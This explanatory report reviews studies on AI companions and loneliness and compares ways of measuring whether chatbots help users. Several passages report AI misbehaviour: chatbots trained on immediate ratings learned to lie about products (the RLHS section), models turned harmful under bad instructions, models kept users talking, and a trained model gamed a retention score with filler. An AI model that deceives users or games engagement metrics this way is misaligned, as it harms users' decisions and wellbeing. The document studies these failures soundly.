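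Another experiment, with 1,381 people, helps explain the effect. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a conversation with a caring companion, by 2.1 points after one with a formal assistant, and not at all after one with a chatbot that could only do grammar, arithmetic and unit conversions. People felt much more heard by the companion, and this seemed to account for most of its advantage. In a final experiment, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking beforehand had affected the answers. People who had talked to the companion still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than those who had talked to the limited chatbot.

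Most of these measurements came minutes after a chat. In the longest experiment, which lasted a week, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered the daily questions about loneliness. Each chat lowered loneliness by about six points on average. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it declined at least as fast among people without a companion, so there was no sign that the relief from each chat built up.

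Temporary relief is still worth having. Someone who eats lunch alone every day might be glad of fifteen minutes of company. People who sent more messages had slightly larger drops in loneliness, so longer conversations can be associated with more relief that day even if the heaviest users are lonelier over a month.

The article appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026, and its abstract still includes the main finding about companions. De Freitas argues in *To Vima* that the best companion apps work well, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether they will isolate people from real relationships.

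### Longer trials and a human alternative

In a two-week experiment, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a fellow first-year student every day, to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or to write a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Texting Sam was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness.

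This seems to contradict the 15-minute experiment, in which a companion did as well as a stranger, but that stranger was an anonymous online worker who left after the chat, while a fellow first-year might become a friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) gives two other reasons for caution. The students who texted each other had met briefly in person first, and it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations.

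Li thinks the chatbot may also have eased loneliness less because it didn't need support itself. The students were more likely to return support when texting a person, and Li suggests that giving support makes people feel that they matter. UBC's own account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, warns that the study doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. Sam, the chatbot, even seemed to improve students' moods.

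Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control group and found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. If the groups were equal in size, a trial this small would often miss an effect below about 0.4 standard deviations, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

A study of Replika found a more favourable result, that talking to the chatbot can relieve loneliness, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness*. This result is useful because anyone can download Replika, whereas De Freitas and colleagues had tested a chatbot they built themselves.

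*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also mentions a New York pilot programme in which loneliness reportedly fell among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot. The decline alone isn't strong evidence that the chatbot helped, since loneliness also fell among people in De Freitas's study who only answered questions about it.

The largest trial, however, found that daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The conversation group also became less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that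 this group also spent less time in person with friends and family.

They still rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did. A company that judged the month by approval or use would have considered it a success.

This is the strongest evidence that emotional use can make people lonelier, because the researchers chose at random whom to ask. The increase may have been small, though. In their preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, the researchers expected to be able to detect an effect as small as 0.06 standard deviations. But an average across everyone they asked understates the effect on those who complied. If the request led half of the group to start having daily personal conversations and changed nothing for the rest, the effect on those who started would be twice the average.

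These participants also differed from most companion users in that a researcher had asked them to talk to an AI about personal matters. Some may have dwelt on problems they would otherwise have left alone. Fréget told Fortune that AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

The French trial and the studies that found relief may both be correct. Severely lonely people have fewer dinners with friends to give up than the average French adult does. The same companion could therefore help the loneliest people and harm those with a reasonably full social life. A trial that gave both groups the same chatbot could test this.

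### Does loneliness come first?

There are three main explanations for the link between heavy use and loneliness. Lonely people may use chatbots more, which researchers call selection. Chatbots may take up time that people would otherwise spend with each other, which is displacement. Or each may feed the other. The explanations make different predictions:

| Prediction | Selection only | Displacement only | Both |
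|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness predicts later use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use predicts later loneliness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Randomly assigning people to more use makes them lonelier | No | Yes | Yes |
| Randomly helping lonely people to make friends reduces their use | Yes | No | Yes |

A single survey can't test any of these predictions. Repeated surveys can test the first two, by estimating a pair of equations:

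loneliness later = a × loneliness now + b × use now

use later = c × use now + d × loneliness now

The numbers a and c measure how strongly loneliness and use persist from one survey to the next. If there is selection, d is above zero, and if there is displacement, b is above zero.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial with Sam, looked for both effects in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in March 2026. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated, and people who felt more isolated later increased their use. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were similar in size.

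On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but use didn't predict a loss of connection. Both measures therefore showed selection into chatbot use, but only one showed harm from it. The broader measure is more stable, so a year may have been too short for it to change much. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

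Folk also avoids calling the pattern a "spiral", because something else in people's lives may cause both changes. A man who moves to a new city in spring may be lonelier by summer and also talk to a chatbot more, without either change causing the other.

Even if both effects are real, loneliness and use keep increasing each other in the equations only if b × d is greater than (1 − a) × (1 − c). Zhang and colleagues estimate that c is 0.43 over a year for intensity of use. If a is 0.8, then b and d would have to average about 0.34, which is several times larger than the links with wellbeing that Zhang's team found. For most people, then, a bad month would probably lead to somewhat more chatting and loneliness, which would then level off. Both effects could still be much stronger for a few people without this being visible in the averages.

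Experiments are better at separating the explanations. The OpenAI and MIT trial could have done so if the researchers had randomly assigned how long people used the chatbot, for instance 5 minutes a day for some and 45 for others. The French trial comes closest, and its result rules out selection as the whole explanation, at least for people who start using AI this way because somebody asked them to.

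Fréget and colleagues measured loneliness and time with other people at the end of the same four weeks, so their study doesn't establish that displacement, or chatbot use replacing time with other people, is the cause. People may have felt lonelier because they went out less, or gone out less because they felt worse. If Fréget is right about rumination, a chatbot could make someone lonelier in ten minutes a day without taking much time away from friends. A company would then need to change how its chatbot talks about people's problems, because a time limit wouldn't help much.

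The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, and lonely people can be expected to seek company wherever they can find it. After the French trial, it also seems likely that some use makes some people lonelier. The evidence doesn't yet show how large this effect is, or whether it happens to people who choose a companion for themselves.

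### If lonely people simply use chatbots more

If selection were the whole explanation and no chatbot had ever made anyone lonelier, heavy use would not be evidence of harm, just as people with headaches taking the most aspirin doesn't show that aspirin causes headaches. But usage would still be a poor measure of how much a companion helps, as aspirin sales are a poor measure of how many headaches aspirin has cured.

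In an invented example, 300 of a companion app's 1,000 users are lonely and talk to it for 30 minutes a day, while the other 700 talk to it for 10 minutes. The company tries two updates. One encourages people to contact old friends, and 100 of the lonely users become less lonely and cut down to 10 minutes. The other doesn't make anyone less lonely, but it makes the app more attractive to lonely people, and 100 more of them join.

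| | Lonely users | Other users | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 300 | 700 | 16.0 |
| After the update that helps people make friends | 200 | 800 | 14.0 |
| After the update that attracts more lonely people | 400 | 700 | 17.3 |

A company that judged the updates by usage would drop the first and keep the second. An A/B test would prevent part of this mistake, because randomly dividing existing users stops newcomers from distorting the comparison. But the update that helped people would still show lower usage in the test, because the people it helped would talk to the chatbot less.

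Retention could mislead the company in the same way if some people who made friends stopped using the app altogether. This problem is specific to needs that a product can satisfy permanently. A companion that helps someone find a partner may lose that person as a customer, whereas a coding assistant that fixes one bug doesn't reduce the number of bugs its user will have next week.

Usage data can still help a company decide which users to survey. Phang and colleagues found that a small share of users had most of the emotional conversations. If lonely people are more likely to seek out a chatbot, many of these users would be lonely whether or not the chatbot made them lonelier. The company could ask its heaviest emotional users how they are and how often they see other people, and analyse their answers separately from everyone else's. If someone's nightly conversations grow from twenty minutes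 to two hours, it would be safer to treat that as a reason to check on them than as a sign that the chatbot is working.

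## Whether meaning-oriented measures do better

Ratings and usage can both rise while users get no better off, so a company might try to measure what it cares about more directly. It could ask whether its chatbot served people's values, relationships, growth or sense of purpose, or it could wait some weeks and find out how they are. No study has yet shown that a chatbot optimised for a measure of either kind leaves people better off. But researchers have partly tested several candidates, and four questions help to compare them:

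- Does the measure track how people's lives go later?
- Can a chatbot raise it without helping anyone?
- What does it cost to collect?
- Whose idea of a good life does it contain?

Giving a thumbs-up takes almost no effort, and it lets users judge by their own idea of a good life. A replacement therefore has to reflect more accurately how people's lives are going or be harder to game.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

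Meta, then called Facebook, tried something similar. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts users see, would favour contact with friends and family, because research suggested that this was better for people than passively watching videos. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and gave each kind a number of points. A like was worth 1, an emoji reaction 5, and a comment of about five words or more 30. If the person responding and the poster were strangers, Facebook multiplied the points by 0.3, so a stranger's six-word insult still earned a post 9 points.

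That summer Facebook's data scientists surveyed users again and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that publishers and political parties had learned to post things that made people angry, because anger drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80%. People did find posts from close friends more meaningful, but staff warned that Facebook was becoming angrier. In 2020 they proposed to stop boosting posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Zuckerberg was open to testing this but, according to an internal memo, wouldn't launch it if it meant losing many "meaningful social interactions". By then the company was protecting that measure, although its own surveys had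 shown within months that it was a poor guide to what people valued.

### Ratings with hindsight

People could also rate a chatbot's advice after they know how it turned out. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

The main test was an imaginary shop. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and can choose between three products. Only the chatbot can see the products' features, so the customer has to ask about them. During training, a larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and picked which of two chatbots had given better service. In ordinary training it made that comparison straight after the decision, while in hindsight training it was first told whether the product met the customer's need.

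The researchers also scored each decision by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable set was available for $800 scored 0.8.

A simplified calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose that a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and p is the probability that the chosen set is suitable:

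expected value of buying = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

When customers rate the chatbot straight away, p is whatever they believe, and the chatbot can influence that. If it falsely says that a set has 8K resolution and the customer is 90% convinced, buying seems worth 0.8. If it honestly says that none of the sets has 8K, the customer leaves with 0, so the lie scores higher. With hindsight, the customer knows that p was really 0, so the lie scores −1 and the honest reply scores higher.

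Chatbots trained on immediate ratings did learn to lie in this way. Their simulated customers became more satisfied while the quality of their decisions fell below zero, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
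| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought, which is good evidence that a later rating can reveal a harm that an immediate one misses. Liang and colleagues also found that immediate ratings of the honest chatbot, which was trained with hindsight, were correlated with how good people's decisions were. They found no significant correlation for the other chatbot.

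Hindsight ratings also let users judge by their own idea of a good life, with better information. Simulating them takes little human labor, since a language model supplied all 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

This method is harder to apply to advice about marriage than to advice about televisions. Participants could find out within the same session whether a television had 8K resolution, but a marriage has no comparable list of features to check. To train a chatbot on relationship advice this way, developers would need a model that predicts what happens after a woman confronts her husband or moves out, and that model might make the same errors about relationships as the chatbot.

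Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcomes matter less than they seem to, because the chatbot can't change those outcomes by misdescribing them. That removes the reward for lying, but the chatbot could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator is too optimistic about. For example, if simulated husbands always respond well to ultimatums, the chatbot will often recommend them.

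Hindsight also misses some mistakes. In the experiment, people learned whether a product suited them only if they bought it, so those who bought nothing couldn't regret missing a good television. A chatbot trained on people's regrets could therefore become too cautious.

### Benchmarks of flourishing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that developers use to compare models. Several organisations have built benchmarks to test whether chatbots support a good life. No real users take part, so a company can run one before every release.

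*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo directs. It has 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than two-thirds have a single correct answer, and most of these come from existing exams. The health questions test knowledge of anatomy, medicine and nutrition, and many of those on meaning come from a philosophy test. Most of the rest are open questions that language models wrote, such as requests for advice based on research papers about character.

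Another language model scores the open-ended answers while playing an expert, such as a financial professional. It answers a list of yes-or-no questions, including whether the user can act on the reply. Simulated experts on other subjects may also score the same reply. For example, if a chatbot answers a question about retirement savings by suggesting that the user talk with their family, the relationships expert can score it too.

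The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven subjects:

overall = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₇)^(1/7)

This gives a low score in one subject more influence than an ordinary average would. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score in 2025, at 72. It scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on everything else. If it had done as well on faith as on health, its overall score would have been about 79. By June 2026 the best models had reached 83–84, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026), which covers 36 models.

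One of the 2025 results casts doubt on whether the marks for open answers measure good advice. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, got 23% of the health exam questions right, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Yet its open answers on health scored 88, well above the 79 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got 70% of the exam questions right. The judge seems to have rewarded replies that sounded caring and practical, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about health. The exam questions lowered Llama's overall score to 44, so the benchmark as a whole was less misleading than the judge's marks alone. But exam questions on subjects like anatomy don't measure how well a chatbot helps someone look after himself either.

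Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to users. Gloo tested GPT OSS 120B in December 2025 and again in June 2026, and the scores for several of its answers on faith rose from 0 to the 70s and 80s. OpenAI published this model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and they don't change. The rise is therefore more likely to come from chance, a difference in how Gloo ran the model or a change in the judge models than from real improvement. Gloo acknowledges that these judge models may change without its knowledge.

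Hilliard and colleagues are open about whose idea of a good life their benchmark uses. Most of its subjects come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He regards religious community, like family, work and education, as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it. The team added faith as a separate subject, partly because of research from a group that studies faith and culture. An atheist could reasonably object that a chatbot loses marks for not helping with something he doesn't want.

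Gloo also runs a version with Christian experts as judges. GPT-5.5 Pro was among the leaders on the general version, with GPT-5 Mini a point or two behind, but on the Christian version GPT-5 Mini scored 78 and GPT-5.5 Pro only 70. Which chatbot is better for human flourishing therefore depends on whose account of flourishing the judges use. Such benchmarks are still useful, since a church may sensibly want a different chatbot from a secular school. But a company with users of every religion and none can't treat the score from one version as a measure of wellbeing for all of them.

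HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, instead tests eight principles, including respect for users' attention and support for healthy relationships. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) reports its results for 15 models in 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. All the models behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. When the researchers told them to disregard human wellbeing, more than two-thirds became actively harmful. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably.

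This is a useful test of how easily another company could turn a model into a manipulative companion by writing bad instructions. It is less informative about ordinary use, since people don't usually ask a chatbot to ignore their interests. HumaneBench is also open source, so a developer could train a model on its scenarios. One of its developers told Rumage that the benchmark's definition of "humane" is only one of several possible definitions.

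ImpactBench, which a team led by the MIT Media Lab released in late 2026, is much larger. It tests for 809 specific behaviours, some desirable and some undesirable, in simulated conversations with teenagers and adults. *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* reports results for ten models in 48,540 conversations. The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they often encouraged healthy ways of coping, but they avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of cases. The tests deliberately put models under pressure, so these figures aren't estimates of everyday behaviour.

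Counting good and bad behaviour separately is sensible, because in a single score a lot of kindness could offset a habit of keeping people online. The team also checked its automatic judge more thoroughly than Gloo did. The judge matched the majority verdict of an outside panel in 83.3% of cases, but the experts on the panel often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on individual behaviours ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect.

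No study appears to have compared any of these scores with outcomes in real users' lives. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that a model can pass a test of supporting people's autonomy without its users becoming more autonomous. It calls linking the scores to real outcomes an essential next step.

A first check of the benchmarks might not require a new trial. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warm or cold chatbots for a month, and both groups ended up with about the same emotional and social health. Researchers could run the benchmarks on those chatbots. If the warm ones scored far higher or lower than the cold ones, the benchmarks would have to be measuring something other than emotional and social health.

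### Asking people whether they feel connected

Simulated conversations leave out the user's own experience, but a company can ask users directly whether talking to the chatbot makes them feel cared for or helps them grow. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) shows how users might answer. It reanalyses a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI for social purposes, three-quarters of whom named a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion.

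Sahandi and Banks asked people how useful they found the AI, how enriching the exchanges felt, how in tune with it they felt, how much they thought it could feel, and how much they regarded it as part of themselves. They then used a statistical method to sort people with similar answers into groups, and found five. They compared the groups on loneliness and on relatedness, which is the need to feel close to others and cared for. Both scales run from 1 to 7, and the estimates are adjusted for hours of use.

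| Group | Share of users | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian (AI purely as a tool) | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded (closest to the AI) | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |

People who were closer to their companion reported much more relatedness. The groups accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. A company that measured relatedness would conclude that close companionship was a great success, while one that measured loneliness would see little difference between most of its users.

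The wording of the questions partly explains the gap. The relatedness questions were about how interacting with the AI affected people's feelings of closeness and care, so people answering them were rating the AI, much as they do with a thumbs-up. The loneliness questions, adapted from the UCLA scale, covered the past two weeks and didn't mention AI. It isn't surprising that people who feel in tune with a companion also say it makes them feel close and cared for.

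The closest group was also the least lonely, contrary to the expectation that intimate users would be the worst off. But it contained only about 30 people, and the survey took place once, so it can't show how their loneliness changed. Their companions may have helped them, or people with plenty of friends may find it easy to feel close to anything, including a chatbot. Users in the middle groups may also have been much lonelier before they started, in which case similar loneliness scores would hide a real benefit.

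A randomised trial can avoid these problems. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots made people feel more understood, but the chatbots did not seem measurably more helpful or improve people's social health. If a company trained a chatbot to make people feel connected to it, warmth would be the easiest way to succeed.

Charm may inflate answers to questions about growth less than it inflates ratings of the chatbot. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study in which people tried three versions of a chatbot that coached them to exercise more. Participants could find the version without empathy more engaging and useful. But their confidence in their own ability and their intention to follow the chatbot's advice grew significantly faster with the empathetic version. A company that relied on users' impressions might have dropped the version that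 did more for their confidence. However, greater confidence doesn't show that people exercised more, and a coach can inflate it with praise.

It would be safer to ask about things that happen away from the chatbot, such as "Did you see a friend this week?" A warm reply from the chatbot could change how a user answers "Do you feel more connected?", but not whether they saw a friend.

### Questionnaires weeks later

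Validated questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 come closest to measuring whether a chatbot helps its users, which the other methods only predict. Anderson and colleagues would use these questionnaires first for evaluation.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a trial of the wellness app Flourish and its chatbot, Sunnie. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. Sunnie talks briefly with students about how they feel, then suggests an activity, such as journaling, walking or complimenting someone. Its designers want it to direct people back to their lives outside the app. Students used the app on an average of 3.5 days a week.

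By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotion than those without it, by about a third of a standard deviation. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster with the app. Flourishing, measured on a scale that covers meaning, engagement, relationships and self-acceptance, stayed the same with the app and fell slightly without it. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress.

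These results are encouraging, especially as other students' loneliness was falling anyway, but they are fragile. The students on the waiting list got nothing, so the extra attention the others received by taking part may explain some of the difference. The researchers tested many outcomes, and most of the significant differences in trend only just passed the usual threshold. Two authors work for the company and sit on its board. Julian De Freitas, whose earlier audit found no manipulative goodbyes in Flourish, advises the company and owns shares in it. The academics who recruited the students and collected the data declared no conflicts.

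Cachia and colleagues tested an app that psychologists had designed with wellbeing in mind. The trial supports careful design and shows that a company can measure outcomes. But because the researchers didn't train a chatbot on users' later wellbeing or use wellbeing scores to choose between versions, the trial can't show whether optimising for wellbeing would do better than optimising for ratings.

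The obstacle is cost. Suppose that a company wants to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in wellbeing between two versions of its chatbot. That is enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. It sounds negligible, but the average would fall by the same amount if one user in twenty lost a whole standard deviation and nobody else changed. The company accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people it needs in each group is:

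n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

The company therefore has to follow up about 12,600 people for a single comparison, and recruit more than that because some will drop out. In the survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, 37% responded again a year later. At that rate, the company would have to start with about 17,000 people in each of the two groups.

The same formula applies to thumbs-up ratings. If 80% of ratings are positive, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations is two percentage points, and the company needs roughly as many ratings as it needed questionnaires. But people give ratings while they use the product. If ChatGPT's users rated one message in a thousand in July 2025, OpenAI would have collected 12,600 ratings in about seven minutes.

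The company can run the trial with fewer people by asking them the same questions before it as well as after. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7, about 3,200 people in each group are enough. The company can also look for bigger effects, because doubling the difference to be detected cuts the number of people needed to a quarter. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group.

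A large company could do all of this. The French trial of daily AI conversations had 12,365 participants, though its researchers had no product through which to recruit them. Time is the greater problem, because Slingshot's eight 48-hour rounds of tests on Ash would have taken more than seven months if each had included a four-week follow-up.

Questionnaires also rest on assumptions about what a good life is. Few people would object to the PHQ-9, since hardly anyone wants to be depressed, but it doesn't measure whether people find their lives meaningful. Broader scales do, so they more often favor one view of a good life over others. For example, a monk who has chosen solitude may score badly on questions about close relationships. General scales can also miss real but narrow help, as they may have in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues.

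### Ash and the search for something faster

Slingshot has tried to find a compromise between retention and the PHQ-9. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts 39 things a user might do after a reply. Some are signs of progress, such as gaining an insight, committing to a change or reporting that they have acted. Others concern the chatbot, such as thanking it or complaining about it, and the rest measure use, such as returning within a few days. The researchers combined 26 of these signals into one score.

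They first tried out different scores on simulated users, which showed how each could go wrong:

| What the score rewarded | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only the user's agreement | Predicted return rose almost as much as with the combined score |
| Signs of therapeutic progress | Users gained more insight but expressed more negative emotion, and predicted return hardly rose |
| Long messages from the user | Users expressed more distress and went over their problems again and again |

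When Zhu and colleagues rewarded signals about how users responded to the chatbot, signs of distress became less common. Users also wrote shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that people were saying less about their distress rather than feeling better. A company that measured wellbeing from what people typed would have mistaken this change for an improvement.

The result for therapeutic progress may not be a failure, because people who talk honestly about a divorce are likely to express more negative emotion than people who talk about the weather. A good therapist wouldn't avoid the subject to keep a client cheerful. But the result suggests that the signals closest to growth are poor at bringing people back, so a company that needs both growth and return visits will have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

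One training method produced a chatbot whose replies degenerated into the same repeated filler, but the model that predicts whether users will return still gave it a high score. The researchers found the fault by reading the conversations.

In a live test, the chosen version of Ash increased both retention over several periods and signs of therapeutic progress. This is better evidence than retention alone, because signs of progress can include events outside the app, such as a user telling Ash that she has finally called her sister. But a chatbot can also learn to keep asking about the sister until the user says yes. The live test also didn't measure depression. Ash is the closest so far to a chatbot trained on a meaning-oriented measure, but nobody yet knows whether the training improved its users' lives.

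A company could test whether meaning-oriented measures do better by training two copies of the same chatbot, one on ratings and the other on signs of progress or on people's later answers about their lives. It would randomly assign volunteers to one copy or the other and question them all a few months later. The questions should come from a scale that the company hadn't used in training. Otherwise it would repeat OpenAI's mistake with thumbs-ups and GPT-4o.
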